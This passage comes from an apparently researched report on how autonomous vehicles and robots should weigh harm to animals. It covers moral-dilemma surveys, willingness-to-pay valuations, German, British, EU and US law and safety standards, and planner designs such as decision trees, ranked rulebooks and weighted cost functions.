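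The researchers then fitted a value-of-life model, which gives each obstacle a single score. To predict a choice, it subtracts one score from the other and converts the difference, *d*, into a probability with the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^−d). A boy scored 2.76 and a man 2.12. The difference of 0.64 gives a 65.5% chance that a driver would spare the boy. The model also allowed for drivers who preferred one lane or disliked changing lanes.

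When drivers had four seconds, the model correctly predicted about 92% of the choices held back for testing. A model with a separate number for each of the 153 possible pairs correctly predicted 89%. The drivers therefore chose roughly as if they had ranked everything on one scale.

An even simpler model, with one score for all animals and one for all single people, did almost as well, at 91%. The dog scored highest among the animals, but the researchers found no particular advantage in scoring obstacles individually. This is only weak evidence that people care equally about a dog and a boar, because many of the pairs set a person or an animal against an object, and those choices are easy to predict. Each condition also had only 909 trials, or about six per pair, so hardly anyone had to choose between the dog and the deer.

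Time pressure made the drivers less consistent. When one lane was empty, they hit the only obstacle in 2.8% of trials with four seconds to choose and in 12% with one second. These were probably mistakes, since nobody had a reason to hit it on purpose. The range of scores also shrank by half. If a person scored 3 points more than a dog, the model would predict that drivers spare the person 95% of the time. With half that gap, it would predict 82%, even if their values had not changed. Split-second choices are therefore a poor record of what people value, which Sütfeld and colleagues take as an argument for letting software decide.

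A second Osnabrück study is often cited alongside the first, but it did not include animals. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2017), 189 people chose between human figures, and most spared the larger group. Some said afterwards that the car had seemed too slow to kill anyone, and one had deliberately driven into the group, expecting to cause only injuries. These participants evidently made their own estimates of risk, although the dilemma was not supposed to involve any.

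Virtual reality may add less than its realism suggests. *How does the method change what we measure?* compares virtual reality dilemmas with written ones and reports only minor shifts in people's choices.

### A score is not an animal weight

Value-of-life scores measure how predictably people choose one obstacle over another. Sütfeld and colleagues suggest that such scales could help a car choose between almost certainly killing a dog and taking a 5% risk of injuring a person. But a planner needs a weight for how much more one matters than the other, which the scores don't measure.

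Surveys that ask people to choose whom to spare measure how many people favor each option, not how strongly they favor it. If every driver thought a person mattered only slightly more than a dog, they would all spare the person, and the gap between the two scores would be huge. If half the drivers thought a person mattered a million times more and the other half preferred dogs, the scores would be equal. The Moral Machine has the same problem. A visitor who gives a dog's death 0.9 times the weight of a person's would choose to save one person over one dog, and so would a visitor who believes in strict human priority.

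Researchers can estimate more precisely how much weight people give to animals by changing the numbers on each side of the choice. If a respondent would save one person over two dogs but not over ten, they give a dog between 0.1 and 0.5 times the weight of a person.

### One person or a hundred dogs

*Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* (Wilks and Caviola, 2021) reports an experiment in which 207 children aged five to nine and 222 American adults imagined two sinking boats and decided which to save. One boat carried people and the other carried dogs or pigs, in numbers from one to 100. Participants could also say they couldn't decide. The table shows the choices with one passenger in each boat.

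| Choice | Group | Saved the person | Saved the animal | Couldn't decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person or dog | Children | 35% | 28% | 37% |
| Person or dog | Adults | 85% | 8% | 7% |
| Person or pig | Children | 57% | 18% | 25% |
| Person or pig | Adults | 93% | 3% | 4% |

When one boat held a person and the other held 100 dogs, 71% of the children saved the dogs, while 61% of the adults saved the person. Wilks and Caviola overstate the adult result in their summary, where they write that almost all adults would save one human over even 100 dogs.

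The 61% who saved one person over 100 dogs either hold strict human priority or give a dog's death a weight below 0.01. The survey stopped at 100 dogs, so we can't tell which. Many of the others apparently would let a person die to save enough dogs, since the share of adults who saved the person fell by 24 percentage points between one dog and 100. Strict human priority therefore has less support than the Moral Machine results might suggest. But a weight of 0.1, which Rethink Priorities' middle estimate for pigs implied for a dog, would be too high for most of these adults.

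Children and adults gave similar ratings of how clever people, dogs and pigs are and how much they can feel, so different beliefs about animals' minds don't explain why the two groups chose so differently. Wilks and Caviola suggest that people learn from society to put humans well ahead of animals, probably in adolescence, because the children's answers did not change reliably between ages five and nine. The comparison is imperfect because adults answered online and children answered a researcher in person. But a second experiment, in which participants said what somebody who always does the right thing would do, gave much the same results.

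People may learn to put humans first, and the view could still be correct, just as people learn that slavery is wrong. But if the view is learned, public opinion could change as habits do, and a company that fixed its software to match today's average opinion might find itself out of step.

Both groups valued dogs more than pigs, and children who regularly spent time with dogs were more willing to save dogs. Participants who saw a smaller gap in intelligence between humans and animals favoured humans less, but the perceived gap in capacity to suffer made no reliable difference. Anyone who thinks suffering is what matters therefore has reason to be cautious about using such answers to set weights.

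### Why people accept more harm to animals

Caviola, Teperman and colleagues (2020) ran ten studies with 4,662 participants on whether it is right to harm a few individuals to save a larger number. People found this more acceptable when the individuals were all animals than when they were all humans. They were less averse to harming animals, partly because they thought animals suffer less and have simpler minds.

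Beliefs about minds were only part of the explanation. Wilks and Caviola cite work in which people still valued humans more than animals when the humans had severe cognitive impairments and were no more capable than some animals. Many people seem to give some weight to species itself, which Singer calls speciesism and Williams defends.

Based on these findings, most people would probably be more comfortable than philosophers such as Regan with machines that kill some animals to protect others, such as a Felixer that kills cats to save bettongs. But the findings come from abstract dilemmas, and a cat owner who lives near a Felixer may feel differently.

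People usually put humans before animals, but some make an exception for their own pets. Topolski and colleagues asked people to imagine a runaway bus that would hit either a pet or a person. About 40% said they would save their own pet over a foreign tourist, but far fewer would save someone else's pet. People were also much less willing to save the pet when the person was a friend or relative. A taxi company can't use these answers directly, because it doesn't own the animals its cars might hit. But they help explain how someone can sincerely say that humans come first and still be furious when a driverless car kills their dog.

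### What a dog's life is worth in dollars

Another approach is to ask how much people would pay. Weimer, Carlson and colleagues surveyed American dog owners about a hypothetical vaccine that would reduce their dog's risk of dying from a disease. They divided the price owners would pay by the reduction in risk, and estimated the value of a statistical dog life at about $10,000. For example, if owners would pay $500 to cut the risk of death by five percentage points, the value is $500 ÷ 0.05, or $10,000.

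The method is in principle the same one used to estimate the value of a statistical life for humans, which the US Department of Transportation sets at $11.6 million. Dividing that by $10,000 gives a ratio of 1,160 to one, or an animal weight of about 0.0009. By that ratio, one person outweighs 100 dogs, which is also what most adults in the boat experiment thought.

Even with so low a weight, braking would often be the better choice. Suppose braking hard for a dog creates a 20% chance that the van behind hits the car, and that such a crash costs $20,000 on average in repairs and injuries. The expected cost is $4,000, well below the value of the dog. Braking would be worthwhile unless the chance of a crash exceeded 50%.

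However, a survey of owners measures what the dog is worth to them, and a richer owner can afford to pay more for the same dog. A stray has no owner to pay for a vaccine, so the method gives it no value. The $10,000 is best understood as a minimum for pets, because it leaves out any value the dog's own interests may have.

### Why a poll is a poor design manual

The Moral Machine's scenarios begin with a brake failure, so respondents can't choose braking, the most common way of sparing an animal. A real car approaching a dog usually has working brakes, and its planner must set how hard to apply them. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* describes a survey that did offer braking. People preferred the car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop, whether or not that gave the best outcome. Many people who would kill a dog to save a person might therefore also want the car to brake for the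 dog.

Every outcome on the website was also certain. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that this is technologically unrealistic, and say they did it to keep the project manageable. This leaves out most of the problem for animals, because a car usually has to choose between a dog that will probably die and a person who will almost certainly be fine, and rarely between two certain deaths. How people choose between certain deaths doesn't show how they would weigh those risks.

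Forcing people to choose can also make them appear to hold preferences that they don't. Paulo and colleagues review experiments by Bigman and Gray in which 96% of people given two options would programme a car to save children over elderly people. Only 39% favoured the children when Bigman and Gray added the option of treating both groups equally and made clear that somebody would still die.

The preference for humans over pets is probably more robust. Awad's team replied to Bigman and Gray that more than 585,000 visitors could adjust a summary of their preferences with sliders, and the preference for humans remained strong. Paulo and colleagues object that people may have wanted to stay consistent with the choices they had just made. But the adults in the boat experiment could say from the start that they couldn't decide, and 85% still chose the person over the dog.

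Some popular preferences are plainly prejudices. Visitors to the Moral Machine spared executives over homeless people about two-thirds of the time, and they also favoured fit people over large ones. Hardly anyone would want a car to act on those preferences. If popularity doesn't justify ranking people by wealth, it can't by itself justify ranking a dog above a pig or a cat. In Paulo and colleagues' account, the philosopher John Harris goes further and calls the whole project useless, comparing it to a vote on whether the world is flat. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) argues more narrowly that testing software with dilemmas can measure only how people judge them on average, and the average may be wrong. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) used this kind of test, giving language models the website's dilemmas, including those involving pets.

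A further problem is that animals can't answer surveys. Some of the people who answer a survey about children and the elderly are elderly themselves, but everyone who answers one about dogs and drivers is a driver, pedestrian or other person who might gain from putting humans first.

### Why public opinion still matters

Awad and colleagues argue that even if ethicists agreed on how driverless cars should behave, their work would be useless if the public rejected the result and refused to use the cars. If driverless cars prove safer than human drivers, that refusal would leave both people and animals worse off. Paulo and colleagues add that philosophers' moral intuitions have not proved more reliable than other people's, and that citizens deserve to be heard on rules they will have to live with. They quote Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the Moral Machine's creators, as saying that the aim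 was never to settle the rules by poll.

This is a good argument for consulting the public, but it depends on how people behave, not only on what they tell researchers. *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers* cites a study by Bonnefon and colleagues in which people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives, but preferred to buy cars that protected the passengers. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* reports that willingness to sacrifice the passenger was highest among people who imagined themselves as pedestrians and lowest among those who imagined themselves as passengers. Similarly, the same person might want a taxi to brake hard for dogs when walking one, but gently when riding in the taxi.

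Relying on public acceptance also protects some animals much better than others. A company whose car kills a neighbourhood cat may face protests, as Waymo did over KitKat, while nobody protests about a toad. A company guided only by public reaction would therefore spare pets, particularly those with names and photographs, and ignore most of the animals its cars kill. Awad and colleagues thought opinions might shift once driverless cars had killed identifiable victims. They collected responses through their website before driverless taxis were common in any city.

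A more useful survey would describe choices that companies face. It could ask whether passengers would accept a journey two minutes longer to avoid a road where hedgehogs cross, or whether a city should accept one extra minor injury a year if its taxis then killed 500 fewer dogs. Totals for a whole fleet are easier to judge than a one in ten million risk per stop. Researchers could vary the number of animals, the size of the risk and the species, including foxes and deer as well as pets. The answers would not settle what an animal's life is worth, but they would show how much delay and danger people would accept to save one.

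## What laws and safety standards already require

A company has to obey the law wherever its machines run, though it can ignore an opinion survey. Germany's rules for driverless cars, for example, explicitly mention animals.

### Germany's Ethics Commission

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed a commission to write ethical guidelines for automated driving. None of its 14 members was a specialist in animal welfare. Rule 7 of the 20 in the Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) gives human life top priority when a dangerous situation is unavoidable. It requires engineers to program cars "to accept damage to animals or property in a conflict" if this can prevent injury to a person.

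The rule covers injuries as well as deaths, so taken literally it puts preventing a passenger's sprained wrist ahead of saving a dog's life. It also treats animals and property alike, but the commission separated them later in its report. It reasoned that people have a duty to protect animals from harm because animals are sentient, even though animals cannot have the same status as humans. If a car can rule out injury to people, protecting "highly developed" animals should always come before avoiding simple, calculable damage to property. A car should therefore scrape a parked van to avoid a dog, even if the repair costs more than anyone would pay for the dog.

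The commission did not explain which animals count as highly developed. Dogs presumably do, but toads may not. The two rules also don't settle most real decisions. If a car brakes for a dog while a van is following some way behind, an injury is unlikely but possible, and the commission did not say how low a risk must be to be disregarded. If every risk counts, a German car could hardly ever brake hard for an animal.

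The commission had doubts about simple rankings because damage to property can injure people later, for example if a road tanker spills its oil or a city loses its electricity. It still ranked people above property, because engineers could implement the rule and it would reduce harm in most accidents. Ranking people above animals needs similar care, because a car that hits a moose under such a rule may kill its own passengers.

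### The Road Traffic Act and its regulation

In 2021 the German parliament amended the Road Traffic Act to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas. Section 1e, set out in the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), requires these vehicles to have a system designed to prevent and reduce damage. If every option would harm some legally protected interest, the system must take into account how important each interest is, treating human life as most important. If people are in danger either way, the system may not rank them by personal characteristics.

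The section does not name animals, so it covers them only as one of the interests that German law protects elsewhere. As the Ethics Commission noted, the constitution and the Civil Code give animals a status separate from property, although many property rules still apply to them. The law therefore protects a pet both as an animal and as its owner's property, but it protects a wild fox only as an animal.

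The Act is also less rigid than the commission's seventh rule. It gives top priority to human life, whereas the commission wanted cars to avoid any human injury, even if that meant killing an animal. An engineer could argue that the Act lets a car risk bruising a passenger's knee to save a dog, though a court might not agree.

The implementing regulation, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), explicitly mentions animals. To avoid collisions, a driverless car must detect the animals around it, predict what they will do, weigh the risks to every interest affected and then brake, swerve or make another suitable manoeuvre. It must do this as well as current technology allows, so the duty could become stricter as technology improves. If thermal cameras became standard equipment, a car that could not detect a deer in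 the dark might no longer comply.

The regulation's technical annex is narrower. Its general duty to avoid collisions covers only road users and uninvolved third parties, and their safety and that of the passengers have the highest priority. The pass criteria for emergency braking cover vehicles, pedestrians crossing at up to 7 km/h and cyclists crossing at up to 25 km/h. A dog often runs faster than 25 km/h and is much lower to the ground than a cyclist.

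Manufacturers must test every requirement relevant to the area where the car will run, at least in simulation. This seems to include the duty to respond to animals, but the annex doesn't say what counts as passing. A manufacturer could simulate a deer in daylight and leave out a hedgehog at night. The Federal Motor Transport Authority chooses its tests from a catalogue the manufacturer supplies, but it may demand further information, so it could press for harder tests.

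Small driverless buses whose passengers may stand or travel without seat belts must normally keep their acceleration to 2.4 metres per second squared. Applied to braking, that limit is gentler than the braking in the example of the dog on the town street. A bus travelling at 50 km/h would hit a dog 25 metres ahead at about 37 km/h, while a bus travelling at 35 km/h would just stop in time. The annex allows firmer braking in view of the danger to people but does not mention danger to animals, so an operator who wants to spare dogs has to rely mainly on low speed.

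A local authority also has to approve the area where the vehicle will run, and may refuse if operating there would conflict with other public concerns. The regulation gives pollution control as an example. An authority could arguably use the same provision to keep buses off a road on nights when toads migrate across it.

### What human drivers owe an animal

German traffic law forbids drivers to brake hard without a compelling reason when another vehicle is following. Courts have usually held that a small animal such as a hedgehog, squirrel or pigeon is not a compelling reason, while a deer can be, because hitting it endangers people. If the car behind hits the one that braked, the rear driver normally bears most of the cost for having followed too closely, but the driver who braked may have to pay a share. If repairs cost €8,000 and a court sets that share at a quarter, the driver who braked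 for a squirrel pays €2,000.

This rule also applies to driverless cars, because section 1e requires them to obey the traffic rules that apply to drivers. It still leaves some room to protect animals, since it allows gentle braking at any time and hard braking when nobody is following. An automated driving system continuously measures the distance to the car behind, which a human driver often doesn't know.

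German courts have also decided insurance and rental disputes about swerving. In 1996 the Federal Court of Justice held that a driver who swerved for a hare at about 90 km/h had been grossly negligent, so the insurer did not have to pay for the damaged car. In 2007 the same court ruled that swerving for a fox is not always grossly negligent. An engineer who programs a car to swerve for hares could not expect the leniency that courts can show for a startled person's reflexes.

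Under Britain's Road Traffic Act 1988, a driver whose vehicle injures a dog, horse, cow, donkey, mule, sheep, pig or goat must stop and either give their details to anyone with good reason to ask or report the accident to the police within 24 hours. The list dates from 1930 and mostly covers animals that were worth money to their owners. It leaves out cats, foxes, deer and badgers. A similar duty in New York does include cats. Both duties protect an animal only if the driver, or the driverless car, detects the impact.

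In most American states, an owner whose pet is killed can recover its market value and sometimes the vet's bills, because the law treats pets as property. Compensation for grief is rare. The Texas Supreme Court rejected it in 2013 for a dog that an animal shelter had put down by mistake. In 2025 a New York trial court allowed a woman to seek damages for emotional distress after a car killed her son's dog while she was walking it on a lead. The court treated the dog as immediate family for that purpose, but its decision does not bind other courts.

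A dog's market value gives a company very little financial reason to brake. Suppose a mongrel is worth $200 and a rear-end crash costs $20,000 on average. A company that considered only these sums would brake hard for the dog only when the chance of a crash was below 1%. If it instead valued the dog at $10,000, the figure implied by owners' survey answers, it would brake hard when the chance was below 50%. Bad publicity probably matters more to a taxi company than the $200, but it helps only the animals that people notice.

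### Automated vehicles in Britain, the EU and the United States

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles under which self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". That standard does not mention animals, but the Highway Code tells drivers to pass them slowly, leave plenty of room and be ready to stop. A self-driving car that sped past a horse would therefore be less safe than a careful driver.

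The standard does less to protect hedgehogs. Careful drivers hit them at night because they cannot see them in time, so a car with lidar could match a careful driver without using its better sensors to avoid them. A minimum standard based on human drivers does not reflect Singer and Tse's argument that greater ability brings greater responsibility. The government could still ask for more, because the Act sets only a minimum for the principles.

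The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles require a car to respond to other road users and to obstacles such as fallen cargo. A dog in the road can count as an obstacle, but the rules set no separate performance requirement for animals. Like the German Act, they prohibit cars from ranking people by personal characteristics when lives are at risk.

The United States has no federal standard for how an automated car must drive, though regulators have begun work on one. According to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration plans to identify "behavioral competencies" for these cars and tests to measure them. The agency will first ask the public and the industry for comments, and aims to finish before President Trump's term ends. Mishaps involving construction zones,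 school buses and emergency crews prompted the effort. The article does not mention animals.

The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants objective standards, so that a manufacturer can be certain whether its car complies. A test with a dummy deer or dog at a fixed distance and speed would fit this aim, whereas a general instruction to take reasonable care of animals would not, because two engineers could disagree about whether a car had followed it. Animal-welfare groups that want a rule would therefore do better to propose a test during the comment period than to ask for a general instruction.

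### Emergency braking

No major rule on automatic emergency braking requires a car to brake for an animal. The German annex takes its pass marks from UN Regulation 152, which many countries use for ordinary cars and vans. That regulation covers other vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, and since July 2026 every new car sold in the EU has needed emergency braking that responds to all three. The American rule adopted in 2024 covers vehicles and pedestrians.

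Carmakers may go further than the rules require, as Volvo has done with large animals, but the rules also give them a reason for caution. Regulation 152 requires manufacturers to minimise needless braking, and the American rule includes tests in which the car must not brake sharply for harmless objects. Carmakers get no credit for detecting cats, and an engineer who lowers the detection threshold to detect more of them makes the car more likely to fail these tests.

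The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr made the braking requirement stricter for driverless cars, which must avoid hitting the test vehicles and dummies at every speed the system allows. Animals may benefit indirectly, because a car that can stop for a child who runs out between parked cars has brakes and sensors good enough to stop for many dogs. The benefit is smaller for cats, which are lower than any of the dummies, and it disappears if the software brakes only for the types of object used in the test.

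### Service robots and ISO 13482

ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), better known as ISO 13482, is an international safety standard for personal care robots, such as servant robots and machines that carry people. It applies only to ground robots that travel at up to 20 km/h, so it excludes cars and drones. It deals mainly with dangers to people but includes domestic animals and property "where appropriate", under the label "safety-related objects".

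Tran and colleagues object that this label makes an animal functionally equivalent to a static obstacle. The criticism is fair, because a robot that stops just short of a dog may still frighten it, which isn't a concern with a chair. The label still has some value, because a manufacturer following the standard has to consider whether its robot could run over a cat's tail, though not whether it could crush a wild hedgehog.

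The next edition may offer animals less protection. The 2024 draft, ISO's *Robotics*, has a scope "limited primarily to human safety" and drops the reference to domestic animals. It also excludes robotic lawnmowers that have their own standard and sets no requirements for robots in road traffic. By mid-2026, the revision had become a final draft awaiting approval.

Animals have long been outside the scope of general machine safety. ISO (2003) stated that its basic standard for machinery designers did not deal with damage to domestic animals, property or the environment, and the 2010 replacement has a similar exclusion. The 2014 robot standard was a small exception, and dropping the phrase would bring the standard into line with general machine safety.

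European manufacturers would still have a legal duty towards some animals. The EU's Machinery Directive requires machines to be safe for people and, where appropriate, for domestic animals and property. The regulation that replaces it in January 2027 keeps this requirement. A manufacturer that follows an official standard can normally presume that its machine complies with the law, but only on the points the standard covers. If the new ISO 13482 leaves out pets, the maker of a household robot will have to show by other means that the robot is safe around them.

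Experts whom Tran and colleagues interviewed saw a regulatory gap for animals and automated machines. One favoured standards over formal laws because committees can revise standards faster. That is true, but the revision of ISO 13482 has taken more than a decade and seems to have widened the gap.

### Cruelty and protected-species laws

Laws against cruelty and against killing protected species apply to people and companies whatever machine they use. Most of these laws depend on what someone intended or knew, which makes them difficult to apply to a company with a fleet, because it can forecast its collisions in a way a single driver can't. For example, if a company's 4,000 taxis each drove 80,000 kilometres a year and hit one cat every 400,000 kilometres, the company could expect to hit about 800 cats a year.

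In England and Wales, the Animal Welfare Act 2006 makes it an offence for someone to cause unnecessary suffering to a domesticated animal if they knew, or should have known, that their conduct was likely to do so. The court considers whether the person could reasonably have avoided or reduced the suffering. Germany's Animal Welfare Act makes it a crime to kill any vertebrate without reasonable cause. The crime requires intent, which under German law can include foreseeing a death and accepting it.

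These laws probably don't make every predictable collision a crime. Carmakers and highway agencies also foresee human deaths, and courts do not treat those deaths as homicide when the precautions were reasonable. A prosecutor would have a better case against a company that knew of a cheap remedy and rejected it. For example, if engineers found that a free software update would halve the number of cats hit, and managers refused it to save a few seconds per trip, the company would struggle to call the resulting deaths unavoidable.

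Companies might respond by not counting the animals they hit, since a figure in an internal report can become evidence. The English test reduces this temptation, compared with a law that requires actual knowledge, because it also covers what a person should have known.

Species protection laws can cover more than cruelty laws because they also apply to painless deaths. The EU's Habitats Directive bans the deliberate killing of strictly protected animals such as otters and bats. In 2006 the EU's Court of Justice held that killing is deliberate if someone intended it or at least accepted the possibility. A driverless taxi company that foresees otter deaths and changes nothing could meet that definition. However, German courts apply the ban to new roads only if the project significantly increases the animals' risk of being killed. A driverless taxi that replaces a human driver on a busy road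 probably doesn't increase the risk significantly, but a new night service along a quiet riverbank might.

The US Endangered Species Act forbids killing listed animals, but the government can permit deaths that are incidental to a lawful activity if the operator applies in advance with a plan to limit them. Several wind farms have such permits. A taxi company planning to run cars through the habitat of the Florida panther, which often dies on roads, could also apply. It would have to estimate the deaths and pay for measures such as wildlife crossings.

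Wind power also provides a precedent for punishing a company over deaths it could foresee. In 2022 a subsidiary of NextEra Energy pleaded guilty to offences under the Migratory Bird Treaty Act and agreed to pay more than $8 million in fines and restitution after at least 150 eagles had died at its wind farms. Since 2025 the US government has interpreted that Act as not covering accidental deaths, so the operator of a fleet that accidentally killed songbirds would be unlikely to face federal prosecution. Eagles still have protection under a separate law.

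Flying a drone can break wildlife law even if the drone never touches an animal. Tran and colleagues found a hunting attorney on Reddit warning that following wildlife with a drone could count as illegal harassment under American state laws. Those laws generally target people who mean to disturb or pursue animals, so it would be harder to prosecute the operator of a delivery drone that frightens deer in passing.

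## Writing an animal weighting into a planner

German law requires a driverless car to weigh the risks to animals along with every other interest affected, but it doesn't specify how much an animal should count. The engineers who write the planner have to put that judgement into a form a computer can use. They could use a decision tree, a ranked list of rules, a set of claims of differing strength or a cost function with an animal weight. Any of these can make a car brake for a dog, but each fails in different situations.

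### Decision trees

A decision tree is a series of questions, usually with yes-or-no answers, that ends in an action. In *Annotated Decision Trees for Simple Moral Machines*, Bendel proposes writing the designers' reasons beside each question and labelling them as moral, economic or safety-related. Anyone who dislikes what the machine does can then find the reason and dispute it. Bendel has worked on encounters between animals and machines since 2012 and published a short book about them in April 2026, according to Robophilosophy's *ACI 2026* (2026).

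In Bendel's decision tree for an animal-friendly car, the car first checks whether anything is in its lane less than 40 metres ahead. If the object is a person, the car makes an emergency stop. If it is an animal, the response depends on the species. The car avoids larger animals and takes special care over rare ones, but it does not brake for insects or molluscs, because if it did, it would hardly ever move in summer. If the object is not alive, the car brakes only if the object is big enough to damage the car or endanger its passengers.

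Bendel acknowledges that a formula based on speed should replace the fixed 40 metres. With a half-second delay, a car can stop within that distance from about 73 km/h if it brakes hard, but only from about 50 km/h if it brakes gently. At 100 km/h, it would detect the animal too late to stop. *Toward animal-friendly robots* (2018) describes a later version that also responds to road signs warning of toads, hedgehogs or deer, which could protect animals that the sensors miss.

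Decision trees work best for machines that can stop safely. *LADYBIRD* (Bendel, 2017) presents a design for a robot vacuum cleaner that spares ladybirds. The robot checks whether something is in its path, whether it is an animal and how big it is, because an animal as large as a cat is not at risk. It then looks for the right colour and for spots, and compares the whole image with known species, since a piece of pizza can also be red and spotted. The same Swiss university later built a prototype mower, HAPPY HEDGEHOG, that stops for hedgehogs. A mower could simply check whether anything other than grass is ahead, because a needless stop does almost no harm.

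On a road, a decision tree needs many more questions. The right response to a dog depends on whether a van is behind, how close it is, whether the road is wet and whether the next lane is empty. A tree with ten yes-or-no questions on every branch has 1,024 endings, whereas Bendel considers 10 to 20 questions in total manageable. A tree also treats each answer as certain. If the software calculates a 55% chance that an object is a dog and a 45% chance that it is a bag, the car follows the branch for dogs as though the chance were 100%. Bendel recognises this problem, and also asks what happens when the software that drives the car conflicts with the software that applies the tree.

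### Ranked rules

A ranking can settle conflicts between goals without listing every situation. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the method its authors used for driverless cars at the company nuTonomy. Each rule is a formula that gives an outcome a score of zero if it complies, and a higher score the more seriously it breaks the rule. A rule against speeding, for instance, might count the seconds spent above the limit. A rulebook ranks these rules. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more seriously, there is a higher-ranked rule it breaks less seriously.

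The company ranks human safety highest and comfort and progress lowest. The working software had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, including rare ones such as "do not scare farm animals", in roughly a dozen ranks.

The rank of an animal rule determines which other rules the car will break to obey it. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) describes a planner with six ranked rules about collisions, lanes and speed. When the car has room to stop for a stationary vehicle, it breaks only a low-ranked rule about speed. When it notices the vehicle too late to stop, it changes lanes, which breaks the third rule. If another vehicle blocks the next lane, it passes on the shoulder, which breaks the second. If engineers ranked a rule against hitting dogs below the lane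 rules and above the speed rules, the car would stop for a dog but never leave its lane for one. Road-safety campaigns give drivers roughly the same advice about deer.

A company that adds a rule for animals after ranking its other rules may give them almost no protection. Censi and colleagues show that a new rule is guaranteed to preserve all the existing priorities only if it ranks below every other rule. An engineer who put the animal rule there would rank a dog's life below a smooth ride. The car would then spare the dog only when doing so was exactly as comfortable and as fast as hitting it.

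If the top rule in a rulebook counts the probability of human harm, people get strict priority, and the car will hit a dog to avoid even the smallest risk to a person. But Censi and colleagues' rules score outcomes, and a planner might evaluate only the most likely outcome of braking, in which the van behind stops in time. Human harm is then zero whether or not the car brakes, so the car follows the rule about dogs and brakes. With the same ranking of rules, the car can therefore hit the dog or spare it, depending on how the software handles unlikely events.

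A planner that ignores small differences in human risk can end up with no best choice. Suppose it treats two manoeuvres as equally safe for people if their risks differ by less than one in a million, and then picks the better one for the dog. Carrying on adds no risk, gentle braking adds 0.6 in a million and hard braking adds 1.2 in a million. Gentle braking then beats carrying on, and hard braking beats gentle braking, because each is better for the dog and the difference in human risk is small enough to ignore. But carrying on beats hard braking, because that difference is too large to ignore. A fixed ceiling on human risk avoids this cycle. The top rule gives every manoeuvre below the ceiling a score of zero, and the animal rule chooses among them.

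Ranking principles also requires deciding whether a dog counts as a living being, as property or as both. Yu and Lu (2024), in *Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic*, rank citizens' lives first, other life second and property third. In their example, Roger and his dog Pongo are in a car that is about to crash. Pongo is both a living being and Roger's property, so two principles protect him, but both rank below the one that protects Roger. The system prints the principles behind its decision so that a designer can check them. It also cancels the duty to protect Pongo without forbidding anyone to save him. A car built this way could still protect the dog whenever that didn't conflict with protecting Roger.

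### Claims of differing strength

In *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023) start from the idea that everyone on the road has a claim to safety that the car should try to satisfy. Their Ethical Valence Theory multiplies each person's expected harm by a valence, a number representing the strength of their claim. A child might have a higher valence than an adult. When the car can't satisfy every claim, it follows a "profile", a rule for choosing between them. One profile minimises the total weighted harm, while another minimises the largest single harm, as long as nobody else's harm rises above a danger threshold.

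The theory was written for people, but engineers could give a dog a claim with a low valence. The choice of profile would then determine whether the number of dogs matters. Under the first profile, ten dogs count ten times as much as one, but under the second they count no more than one, because the car's choice depends only on whoever would suffer most. This is close to Regan's view that the number of dogs in the lifeboat makes no difference.

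The second profile's two restrictions suit animals well. The car must obey traffic law, and it must not endanger people who had no part in creating the danger. Evans and colleagues give the example of never driving onto the pavement. Such a car could brake to save a dog but could not swerve towards a pedestrian to do so.

Valences also affect ordinary driving, since the car keeps further away from road users with stronger claims. This could help animals more than any rule for emergencies, but a very low valence would remove that benefit. The theory's penalty for driving close to someone is an abstract score, not a number of deaths or dollars. Multiplying it by 0.001 would leave a loose dog with almost no extra room, even on an empty street where giving it two metres would delay the car by a second. An engineer would need one number for how far to keep from a dog and another for how much human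 risk to accept to save it.

Evans and colleagues want valences to reflect what the public finds acceptable, but they insist that a valence should capture things such as vulnerability and fairness, not popularity. That distinction is hard to maintain for animals. A hedgehog is at least as vulnerable as a kitten, but a valence based on public reaction would almost certainly favour the kitten.

### A weighted cost function

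*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a planner that handles unlikely events directly. It generates many possible paths and calculates every road user's risk on each one, multiplying the probability of a collision by the harm it would do, scored from 0 to 1. It rejects paths above a maximum acceptable risk unless it has no alternative. It then adds up scores for risk, comfort and progress, and chooses the path with the lowest total.

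The risk score combines four aims: a low average risk, similar risks for everyone, a low worst-case harm, and less weight for people who caused the danger. In 2,000 simulated traffic scenes, a version of the planner without the fourth aim greatly reduced the highest risks to pedestrians and cyclists compared with a planner that protected only its passengers. The risks to passengers stayed similar. The planner does not count property damage or harm to animals.

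Simply adding animals to the list of road users would have strange effects. If two people and 20 pigeons are nearby, the average divides the people's combined risk by 22 instead of 2, so their safety counts for only an eleventh as much against comfort and progress. Under the aim of equal risk, raising a passenger's risk towards a dog's higher risk would count as an improvement. A dog that ran into the road would also lose protection for causing the danger, as a reckless pedestrian would, although it cannot know the traffic rules.

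The harm model would need changing too. Geisslinger and colleagues estimate injuries from American crash records, mainly using how much each party's speed changes on impact. If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a stationary 20-kilogram dog at 50 km/h, the dog's speed changes by about 49 km/h and the car's by less than 1 km/h, so the model correctly predicts little danger to the people in the car. But a moose kills people by coming through the windscreen, and the change in the car's speed doesn't capture that danger. If the same car hits a 500-kilogram moose at 80 km/h, its speed changes by only 20 km/h, which suggests a survivable crash.

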